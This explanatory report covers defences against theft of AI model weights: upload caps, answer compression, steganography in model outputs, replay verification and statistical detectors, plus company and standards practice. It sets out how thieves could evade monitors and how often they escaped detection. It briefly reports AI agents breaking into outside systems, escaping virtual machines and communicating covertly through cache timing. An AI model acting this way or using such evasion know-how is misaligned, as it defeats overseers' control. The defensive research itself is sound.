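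At 160-fold compression the file would be 12.5 GB. Sending it out in a single hour would raise the site's traffic by 2.5 sigma, usually not enough to cross the 4-sigma threshold, but would raise the sending server's own traffic by 18 sigma. Compression also shortens fast thefts. A 125 GB file takes 100 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection, which is less than one five-minute bin. An alarm that runs only when a bin closes can't stop that transfer, so the company has to rely on a limit already in place.

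Brown and colleagues modeled a thief who hides data inside the answers sent to 200,000 accounts, with the hidden data equal to a tenth of the volume of those answers. Stealing a 3.6 TB model through text answers alone would take about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days at 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is fixed at 0.1% a day, that compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.25% to 83%.

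The 0.1% figure describes a very weak defender, since the 4-sigma threshold at the invented site goes off by chance on about 0.08% of days with no theft. A fixed chance of detection also ignores how fast the data leaves, which the paper lists as a limitation. The theft it describes is harder to detect than ordinary copying in one respect, because data hidden in answers need not add any volume. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows that catching such a slow leak requires combining evidence from many answers.

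The compression itself may expose the theft, because it runs on the company's own servers, and a team that monitors processor use could notice a job that serves no customer. Brown and colleagues accept that this could be detected, though they think a thief could reduce the risk by working in smaller pieces. They also warn that the load on inference servers varies a lot, which makes unusual activity harder to spot.

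### Making stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves. The simplest is extra training that makes the weights harder to compress. On a small Qwen model, this made the compressed weights 3% to 10% larger. At that rate, the 125 GB file would grow to between 129 and 138 GB, which would make almost no difference to a detector.

Another defence changes the stored weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks don't fit together. Buck Shlegeris proposed it in 2023, and it would be most useful against slow thefts, which traffic forecasts are worst at detecting. But researchers found that a thief could largely reverse the changes with standard matrix calculations. They easily recovered working weights for one layer, though recovering a whole model at once looked much harder. The defence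 may force a thief to spend more time and computing power, but a company should not count on it to make slow thefts useless.

They considered the third defence, a forensic watermark, the most promising. The company makes tiny changes to the weights of each copy to record when and where it was stored. Adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the mark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole mark. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark, and they assumed other layers would behave like the one they tried.

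A watermark cannot prevent theft, but if a stolen copy turns up, investigators can use the mark to identify a server and a date. If the company has kept its traffic records, they can then examine a few weeks of that server's traffic, where a leak too small to notice in the site's yearly total may be obvious.

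## Do limits on uploads work better than forecasts?

An upload limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works better than a forecast against a fast theft because it slows the transfer even if no one has noticed it. A theft slow enough to stay under the cap is unaffected, and only a forecast might reveal it.

### The case for a hard cap

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) argued for capping uploads in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He noted that most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small files, whereas model weights are huge. If a company strictly limited total uploads from its inference servers, an attacker might be unable to get the weights out even after taking control of every server.

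A cap is also simpler than a forecast, which depends on traffic history, settings and an analyst's judgement. A cap needs only a device that counts bytes and stops uploads at a limit. A very basic processor can do that, and engineers can be more confident in it than in a modern server with millions of lines of software.

The obstacle to limiting uploads is that customers need their answers, which may add up to as much data as the weights. Greenblatt estimated the ratio of answers to weights from the economics of training. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers derived in 2022, the most efficient model for a given training budget has about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. If customers used far more computing than training did, the company would do better to train a bigger model. Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to process at most ten to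 a hundred times as many tokens for customers as it was trained on, and perhaps fewer. Most of those would be customers' inputs, which never have to leave the data centre.

Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book for each of the eight billion people on Earth. At 100,000 tokens per book, compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. A second estimate, based on Altman's count of 100 billion words a day, gave 200 trillion tokens over six months.

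That traffic estimate has held up well. OpenAI's API alone was producing about 160 trillion tokens every six months in 2025, if one token in ten is output. The estimate of model size has not held up, since public estimates for leading models range from 1 to 10 TB. Compressed to 0.1 bits a token, six months of that API's answers would take up 2 TB, about as much as one model. At 1.7 bits, which researchers have achieved on ordinary conversations, they would take up 34 TB. A cap on the total data a popular model sends is therefore infeasible for now, but a cap on the daily rate can still slow theft.

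Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force anyone stealing the weights to get past physical security, for example to carry out a drive. Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence without guaranteeing this. These are informal guesses, made after 30 to 50 hours of thinking about the subject. Greenblatt did not claim to be a security expert and asked AI companies, which know their own traffic, to investigate further.

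The strictest version of the proposal is a concrete building with a single entrance, through which every cable passes. Outgoing data cables would be physically incapable of high speeds. Optical splitters would copy the outgoing signal to several separate counters, some built from different hardware in case a supplier had planted a flaw. Guards would search staff leaving the building.

A company can start with a much cruder limit, the speed of an ordinary network cable. Over a 1 gigabit per second cable, a 2 TB model takes at least 4.4 hours to transfer.

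Even a perfect cap on uploads leaves other dangers. An intruder who controls the servers could run the model there, without the company's monitoring, and never need to move the weights. An intruder could also train a smaller model to copy the large one and steal that, though Greenblatt thought the weeks of computing required would be hard to hide. Compression is the more pressing problem, since a 16-fold reduction would shrink the 2 TB file to 125 GB.

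### Sending answers in fewer bits

Text compresses well, so a company can make its answers smaller before they cross the capped link and then tighten the cap. Greenblatt's scheme uses two data centres and a second, weaker model that the company wouldn't mind losing, such as an open model or one several years old:

1. The outer data centre receives a customer's question, gives it a number and passes it to the inner data centre.
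2. The inner data centre, the only place that holds the valuable weights, generates the answer.
3. It compresses the answer with the help of the weak model.
4. It sends the compressed answer and the number out through the capped link.
5. The outer data centre restores the text with its own copy of the weak model and sends it to the customer.

The compression method, arithmetic coding, spends few bits on tokens that the weak model finds predictable. A token to which the weak model gave a probability p costs −log₂(p) bits:

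```
probability 0.90:   0.15 bits
probability 0.50:   1 bit
probability 0.01:   6.6 bits
```

The better the weak model imitates the strong one, the less data the company has to send. Engineers can train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and can also train the strong model to write shorter answers that the weak one can easily predict.

Customers expect to see answers as the model writes them, so the inner data centre has to send many small messages. Greenblatt suggested that each message carry ten tokens from each of 128 answers. At 0.1 bits a token, each message would hold 128 bits of content. Standard internet headers add 320 bits to each message, so the company would need its own protocol with smaller headers.

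Fabien Roger ran a first experiment for the post with the open Pythia models. A small model trained to imitate a larger one could compress the larger one's answers to less than one bit per token. Larger pairs of models did better, but reaching 0.1 bits per token looked unlikely without further measures. The larger model always chose its most probable next token, which makes text easier to predict than the varied answers most chatbots give.

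In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured compression on more realistic text. They report the ratio of compressed size to original size, counting the original as about 17 bits per token. On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a ratio of 0.18. They then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on separate topics such as code or creative writing. Using the right adapter halved the ratio to 0.09. Software that guessed the topic from the customer's question alone chose the right adapter only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even the wrong adapters helped.

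All these methods give customers exactly the same text, but a company that can accept different wording can compress its outputs further. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve competition maths problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. Arithmetic coding of the rewrites gave a compression ratio of 0.039, or 0.034 when they chose the most compressible of ten rewrites. They did not test whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful for teaching, and a customer who wants a full report or a working program needs more than a summary.

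Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the capped network, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers them from inside, and Haiku revises the draft. The questions don't need to cross the link, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones. The ratio is between 0.0006 and 0.0037, depending on the length of the answer that the ten bits replace.

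On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. On harder tests it solved 7% to 38%, so the method is a long way from replacing ordinary answers. Much of the improvement also came from Haiku checking its own work. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the school maths problems, against 23% with Opus's help. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, it recovered 6.5% against 7.9%. Opus could also see the correct answers during the main tests, which a real service could not. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

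The next table applies these ratios to the invented site, assuming all of its 2.4 TB a day is plain text at four bytes a token. The last column shows how long a thief would take to steal a 2 TB model if they could use that entire volume.

| How answers leave | Tested on | Bits per token | Uploads per day | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | 32 | 2,400 GB | 20 hours |
| Gzip, a common compression program | Real conversations | 13 | 980 GB | 2 days |
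| Arithmetic coding, general model | Real conversations | 3.1 | 230 GB | 9 days |
| Arithmetic coding, adapter chosen from the question | Real conversations | 1.7 | 130 GB | 16 days |
| Brief rewrite, then arithmetic coding | Competition maths | 0.7 | 50 GB | 40 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Maths, science and code | 0.01 to 0.06 | 1 to 5 GB | 1 to 7 years |

The adapters make the site's uploads about 19 times smaller than plain text, but a thief who compresses the weights 16-fold almost cancels out that gain. Rinberg and colleagues note that weights are generally harder to compress than text, and the thief's method needs repair work afterwards. But the two figures are close enough that a company gives the thief an advantage if it leaves its answers uncompressed.

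A service can also send less by keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre, or by generating several answers there and sending only the best. Greenblatt would put the company's own researchers, who may download huge test results, in a neighbouring data centre with its own cap. For services that produce images or video, Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble the final output, so the cap on the language model only has to allow for text.

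The earlier paper by Rinberg and colleagues adds a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. A thief then needs someone outside to keep sending requests, which gives the company a reason to check who its customers are.

### How much room a cap leaves a thief

A flat hourly cap leaves a lot of room for theft when traffic is below its peak. The invented site sends 140 GB an hour at its afternoon peak, so a flat cap would have to be around 155 GB an hour to allow for random variation. That permits 3,720 GB a day, but the site needs only 2,400 GB. A thief who used the spare 1,320 GB a day could steal a 2 TB model in 36 hours.

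A token bucket wastes less. It is a standard way to limit network traffic, and its tokens have nothing to do with those of a language model, so "credits" is a clearer word here. The limiter keeps a balance of credits, and each byte sent uses one. New credits arrive at a steady rate until the balance reaches its maximum. When the balance runs out, traffic has to wait for more. The most that can leave in any period is:

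```
maximum sent = starting balance + refill rate × time
```

The invented site could refill the bucket at 105 GB an hour, 5% above its average traffic, and set the maximum balance at 300 GB. The daytime peak uses about 250 GB of the balance, which recovers overnight, and the other 50 GB covers random variation. No more than 2,820 GB can leave in any 24 hours. Over longer periods the spare capacity is only 5 GB an hour, so the same theft takes 17 days instead of 36 hours.

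The bucket still needs a top speed, such as the flat cap's 155 GB an hour. Without one, the full balance of 300 GB, more than twice the size of the compressed weights, could leave over a 10-gigabit connection in four minutes.

These times assume that customers still get their answers. A thief who used the entire allowance could take 2 TB in about 16 hours, but the site would stop serving customers and the company would soon find out. The thief is therefore limited to the slack between the cap and normal use, and can use it only until someone investigates. Greenblatt similarly doubted that an attacker could divert a large share of a service's uploads for long, because this would require faking a lot of customer traffic or tampering with real answers.

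A thief could free up a little room under the upload limit by dropping some customers' answers. The company can check for this by counting the answers customers receive, on servers outside the capped network, and comparing that count with the number of requests it accepted.

### Using a cap and a forecast together

On its own, the token bucket would let a thief take 5 GB an hour for 17 days. That extra traffic is one sigma at the invented site, so if the site also used a forecast, the CUSUM with a limit of 10 would raise an alarm after about 14 hours on average. The thief would have 70 GB by then, or 3.5% of the model, and 110 GB if an analyst took another eight hours to respond.

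A fast theft would cross the 4-sigma threshold within the first hour, and the cap would then limit how much data could leave before anyone acted. The next table shows the most that could leave in nine hours, allowing one hour for the alarm and eight for the response. It assumes the theft starts at the worst time of day and customers' traffic continues normally. In the last row, the cap is 19 times tighter because the company compresses its answers.

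| Protection, in addition to the forecast | Most a thief could take in 9 hours | Share of a 2 TB file | Share of a 125 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit connection | The whole file | 100% | 100% |
| Flat cap of 155 GB an hour | 780 GB | 39% | 100% |
| Token bucket | 420 GB | 21% | 100% |
| Token bucket, with compressed answers | 22 GB | 1% | 18% |

Only the cap in the last row protects a compressed model. The other caps would help if software cut the connection soon after the alarm, but the company would need that software to work and would have to be willing to let it interrupt a service without a person's approval.

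A forecast that keeps learning can gradually include a steady leak in its baseline, while a cap stays where engineers set it. But the cap does not slow a year-long theft of 0.23 GB an hour, which fits easily within 5 GB of slack.

The main drawback of a tight cap is that it must be raised as legitimate traffic grows. The product launch from the earlier example, which permanently adds 40 GB an hour, would empty the bucket within a day, and customers would wait for their answers until someone raised the cap. A company whose traffic grows by 5% a month would have to raise it every month. If software raised the cap automatically whenever traffic rose, the cap would become another adaptive forecast and lose its main advantage. It is safer to have two people approve each increase and record the reason. The forecast can show them weeks ahead that the slack is running out.

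### What companies say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's first limits on outbound bandwidth as "preliminary". Anthropic was introducing more than 100 new security controls at the time. Most followed established practice, but the company described the bandwidth limits as more unusual and experimental than the other controls.

Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. It had not reached that point yet. Early on, setting limits forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved detection. Unusual bandwidth use could already trigger blocking, so Anthropic was pairing the cap with some form of anomaly detection. It also said it might eventually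 have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

By February 2026, Anthropic had stopped calling the controls preliminary and listed them first among ten notable measures for protecting weights. It said they made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. Two other measures on the list support the cap. One stops people from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and the other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with a valid password. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic classed weight security as a "blocking intervention", together with sandboxing and code review.

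A cap protects only the network where the company has installed it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models reached real computer systems from a third party's test environment, so a cap on Anthropic's own clusters would probably not have applied there. The same problem arises when a cloud provider serves the model. In 2025 Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security controls and gave nine examples, including audit logs and multi-factor authentication. The examples did not include bandwidth limits, though the list may not have been complete.

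OpenAI has gone further and now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Network and cloud perimeters cut off the entire cluster, which amounts to an upload limit of zero to the internet. OpenAI introduced the rule to stop models in training from acting online, after some had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The rule should also make the weights harder to steal.

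OpenAI learned that small exceptions to a limit matter. After the July incident, it reduced the connections its training systems could use but kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company had AI agents attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. A volume forecast would have had trouble detecting theft through such connections, because they carry little data and few people think of them as ways out of the network.

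The agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and found a way to communicate with each other by timing how quickly a processor's cache loaded data. These details come from Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, which adds that OpenAI fixed the flaws and built an "offline world" of stored web pages for agents to practise on. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until its safeguards justify wider access, but has not said which safeguards would be enough.

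Where a connection has to stay open, a company could limit the loss by halting a suspicious job quickly. Suppose it could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A 10-gigabit connection carries 44 GB in that time, which is 2% of a 2 TB model but a third of the compressed one. The 35 seconds start only when the order is given, so the total delay also depends on how quickly a detector raises the alarm. Stopping a model's output is also different from cutting a network connection, and a human thief with access to the files might not need the model to be running.

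Offline training does not solve the problem for inference, because an inference service has to send outputs to its customers. The finished weights must also be moved from the training cluster to the inference servers. Greenblatt suggested carrying them there physically.

### What the security standards ask for

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defined five security levels, ranked by the strength of the attacker a company should be able to withstand. Level 3 (SL3) covers organised cybercrime and insiders, and Level 5 (SL5) the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

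RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, turns the third level into 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND expects companies to be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. It adapted the controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its summary doesn't single out any limit on outbound traffic. The NIST catalogue includes a control called "Prevent Exfiltration", which requires organisations to prevent unauthorised transfers and test whether data can get out, but sets no numbers. One of the many techniques it suggests is analysing traffic for departures from the expected volume and type, as a forecast does.

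*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is much more specific about caps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft in March for a task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. They assume attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts with several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design puts all work on the most sensitive models inside a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building.

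The draft standard requires hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if every other defence failed and nobody detected the attempt. Each organisation sets its own limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The draft also requires bandwidth accounting, monitoring for hidden messages and analysis of traffic profiles. It therefore uses a cap to limit the loss and detection to find the thief, as in the invented site's table.

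Thiergart and colleagues say this works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the organisation needs other controls. Greenblatt faced the same obstacle, but Thiergart and colleagues avoid most of it by choosing a different main use. They have in mind a company whose AI systems do most of its research, and whose models are valuable more for work inside the company than for serving customers. Researchers can then keep data-intensive systems inside the enclave and send out only summaries or high-level plans.

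A strict cap also hinders legitimate copying. Under the draft, any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several sites exchange huge amounts of data between those sites, which the draft says may become infeasible. One speculative alternative is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying drives between them. The task force lists the problem as an open question and is asking for solutions.

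The SL5 Task Force aims to give AI companies the option of reaching Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at these companies falls short of SL5, and that AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before security catches up.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also describes a design for a data centre that runs models at this level. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. A diode that brings questions in could not carry weights out. RAND says companies could build such centres now with proven technology. But it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use, because the software is fixed, connectivity is limited and few people may enter.

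### What companies have not disclosed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the size of its upload limits, how much slack they leave above normal traffic or how often staff raise them. It is also unclear how legitimate copies of weights get past the limits. Sending a multi-terabyte model to a partner's cloud would exceed any tight limit, so a company needs either an exception or a separate route, and must protect whichever it uses. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, but did not say whether any of these exceptions or bypasses applied to bandwidth.

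Companies have good reasons to keep the exact limits of alarms and the locations of caps secret, since thieves could plan around a known limit and might learn from a cap's location which connection to avoid. But a hard cap is supposed to work even against an attacker who knows its size, so a company could publish the shortest time it would take to send its most valuable weights out over the network if every alarm failed, for both the full file and a compressed one. Outsiders could then compare that time with how long the company takes to respond to an alarm.

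## Can weights leave inside ordinary model answers?

A compromised inference server can hide stolen data in the wording of its answers. A language model usually has several sensible choices for the next token. It gives each one a probability, and software on the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. A thief who controls that software can make some of the picks depend on the stolen data instead. An accomplice posing as a customer then recovers the data from the answer's wording. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

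A volume forecast cannot detect weights hidden in a model's answer, because the answer has a normal length and is sent at a normal speed to an address the company expects to serve.

If answers carrying stolen data must look exactly like honest ones, they can hide no more data than the randomness in the honest token choices. Where only one token makes sense, the choice can't carry any data, and where two are equally likely, it can carry one bit. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured this randomness at about 0.39 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and 0.74 bits for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

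If the invented site's 2.4 TB a day were all plain text, it would be about 600 billion tokens. At 0.39 bits each, they could carry 29 GB of hidden data a day. At that rate, a 2 TB model would take 68 days to leave, and the 125 GB compressed copy would take just over four. The thief would have to control every server and receive every answer to reach that rate, so a real theft would take longer.

### Filters for improbable text

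A thief who doesn't care how the answers look can send far more data. A freely chosen token carries about 16 bits, because a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the resulting text is gibberish. Software can search for obvious signs such as long runs of numbers, although Rinberg and colleagues consider such rules easy to evade.

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed a better filter. A small language model reads all outgoing text and calculates its perplexity, which measures how much the text surprises the model:

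```
perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)
```

Here p is the probability the small model gave to each token that appeared. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. For tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 65,000, the perplexity is typically 65,000 or more. The company can block or investigate text whose perplexity is too high.

The filter can run after the answers have gone out, so customers don't have to wait for it. It can also make many mistakes and still be useful. Karvonen calculated that if 1 GB a day escaped filtering, a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days to leave. The 125 GB copy would take 125 days.

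Readers of the proposal objected that a thief can hide data in natural text, which the filter would pass. One also argued that compressing the answers with the small model and tightening the upload limit is strictly better, because the limit holds however the thief disguises the data. Karvonen replied that a thief might control only some of the machines, and that the company could filter the text before compressing it.

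The filter will also flag some legitimate answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model assigns a lower probability to a correctly generated list of random numbers than to a list of consecutive ones. A perplexity filter can therefore force a thief from 16 bits per token down to roughly the 0.4 bits that natural text allows with little compute, but it can't reduce the leak much further.

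### Replaying the request

A company can do better by working out which words the model should have produced. The server's choices only look random. They come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same model, question, settings and seed should give the same answer again. Rinberg and colleagues built a defence on this:

1. A gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs every question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
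2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It uses a trusted copy of the model, with the same seed, to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. The security team investigates if the answers differ by more than honest servers normally do.

Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

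```
total = score + temperature × noise
```

The temperature controls how varied the answers are, and the seed determines the noise added to each word's score. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model scores "good" at 5.0, "fine" at 4.6 and "strange" at 2.0. If the seed gives noise of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, the totals are 5.3, 5.5 and 2.1, so the server should send "fine". If it sent "good", the gap from the highest total is 0.2, which a small difference in calculation might explain. If it sent "strange", the gap is 3.4, which is much harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues use this gap to measure suspicion, and it plays a similar role to the residual in a traffic forecast.

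Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the verification server reads the question and the logged answer in a single pass and gets the model's predictions for every position at once. Since each prediction is based on the logged text, an early mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The server can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

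A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a second server, but it is far too slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running and proving one inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours.

Checks that ignore the seed are faster but weaker. One such check tests only whether each token was likely. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded copy of a model until its average likelihood matched the original's, this check did little better than chance, while the seed-based test still worked well. Another check compares the model's internal calculations with a trusted copy's, but it can't show that the server sampled the tokens correctly, since a thief could run the correct model on any text.

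### Why honest servers disagree

Uncompromised servers don't always reproduce an answer exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds up billions of numbers for each token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the tokens' scores, which sometimes changes which token is chosen.

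Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". The type and number of processors also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

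Engineers can remove much of this noise. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload on a smaller model slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a popular program for running models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that the approach requires new code for each calculation and slows the server down even when little of the work needs to be reproducible.

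If inference were exactly reproducible, any mismatch would be suspicious. But exact reproduction requires the verification server to use the same software and type of processor as the inference server, and a company that runs its models on several types of processor would still need to allow for some noise.

To measure the noise, a team generates answers on trusted machines, replays them, and records how often and by how much the replays differ from the originals. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens matched on every combination of hardware and software tested. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost all tokens matched on identical hardware, but only 97% did on an older processor and 95% with different serving software. Even with the wrong seed, 85% matched, because most tokens are predictable whatever the seed.

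A commercial service can be noisier than a test machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation, compared with 99.8% when they ran Llama 3.1 8B themselves.

### How much data replay lets through

Rinberg and colleagues calculated a limit that applies to any method of hiding data in the wording of answers. They counted how many tokens the verification server would accept as honest at each position. A thief can send nothing at a position where the server accepts only one token, at most one bit where it accepts two, and at most three bits where it accepts eight.

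In a test of replay, four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B) each answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for stolen data. That slows a theft by a factor of at least 200, so a 1 TB model that could have left in about a day would take more than 200 days. The protection was only slightly worse with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

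The factor of 200 applies to a thief who could otherwise send any tokens. A freely chosen token carries 16 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. A thief who was already keeping the text natural could send only about 0.39 bits per token, so the guaranteed slowdown for that thief is closer to five times. The real slowdown is probably larger, because 0.08 bits is an upper limit that would be hard to reach in practice.

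The paper gives two figures for the false alarm rate, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the invented site checked all 600 billion of its daily tokens, a 1% rate would produce 6 billion false alarms a day and a 0.01% rate would produce 60 million. Either way, the company has to combine the results for many tokens before it acts, and the paper leaves the method to the company.

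The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The verification server must run honest code. It holds a copy of the weights, so it needs protection too, but it sends out little besides its verdicts and can have a very low upload limit.
- The logs must record every answer exactly as it left, and nobody may be able to change them afterwards.
- The thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check.
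- The seeds must come from a trusted source, because a thief who can choose them can use that choice to send data.
- The thief must have no other channel, such as the timing of the replies.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet after a serious break-in, since an intruder who reached the inference servers might also reach the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a separate team run it, or using a version of the code from before the intrusion. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. They expect replay to work with it if the servers record how they chose each token.

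Replay can also find ordinary faults, which gives companies another reason to use it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that stopped Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found benign mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model. Between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

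The position of a mismatch is more informative. When the replay's two leading candidates were almost tied, honest servers disagreed with it 10% to 40% of the time. When the leader was far ahead, they did so less than 0.1% of the time. The detector therefore checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the leader was ahead by more than a set margin. It updates a running score after every answer:

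```
new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))
```

The score starts at 1. A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The weight λ depends only on earlier answers. The detector keeps a separate score for each of seven margins and raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 4. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 4.6, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.6. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a thief's changes put mismatches in half the answers, the score grows about 2.8 times with every two answers and reaches 200 after about 11 answers.

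According to a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated q, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, no matter how long the detector runs. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. A CUSUM also adds up evidence, but with a fixed limit it will eventually give a false alarm.

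The researchers tested two kinds of attacker on sequences of 250 answers. The weaker attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the replay will produce. The stronger attacker knows the seed, so it can make its changes look more like the noise in honest answers. The last two columns show the highest rate at which the stronger attacker hid data and how often the detector caught that attacker.

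| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before alarm | Stronger attacker: bits per token | Stronger attacker: sequences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The detector caught the weaker attacker in every sequence and never raised an alarm on honest answers. The researchers also tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token rated "dangerous" under the categories from Rinberg and colleagues. This rule missed the weaker attacker every time and gave a false alarm on at least 98% of honest sequences. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed acting on a single token, so the comparison mainly shows that a company needs a careful way to combine evidence from many tokens.

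The two models on which the stronger attacker mostly escaped are mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the model process each token. Their honest servers had three to four times as many mismatches, including more at positions where the leading token was well ahead, which gave the attacker more noise to hide in. The extra mismatches may occur because rounding changes which parts of the model handle a token, but four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design causes them. On Qwen3-32B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, the detector caught every sequence at 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6% at 0.010.

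The researchers estimated q from only 125 answers per model and built all the test sequences by resampling another 250. They also ran one request at a time, so results from a busy server would probably be noisier. The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay like those used to estimate q, so the company has to repeat the measurements after every significant change to any of them.

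A company can weaken a strong attacker by keeping the seed on a separate trusted device. It can also stop returning token probabilities, which the tested attacks needed to recover the data. Anthropic's API already leaves them out, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a slower attack could work without them.

### What can still get out

The next table applies these rates to the invented site's 600 billion tokens a day, again assuming the thief controls every server and receives every answer.

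| Situation | Bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time for 2 TB | Time for 125 GB |
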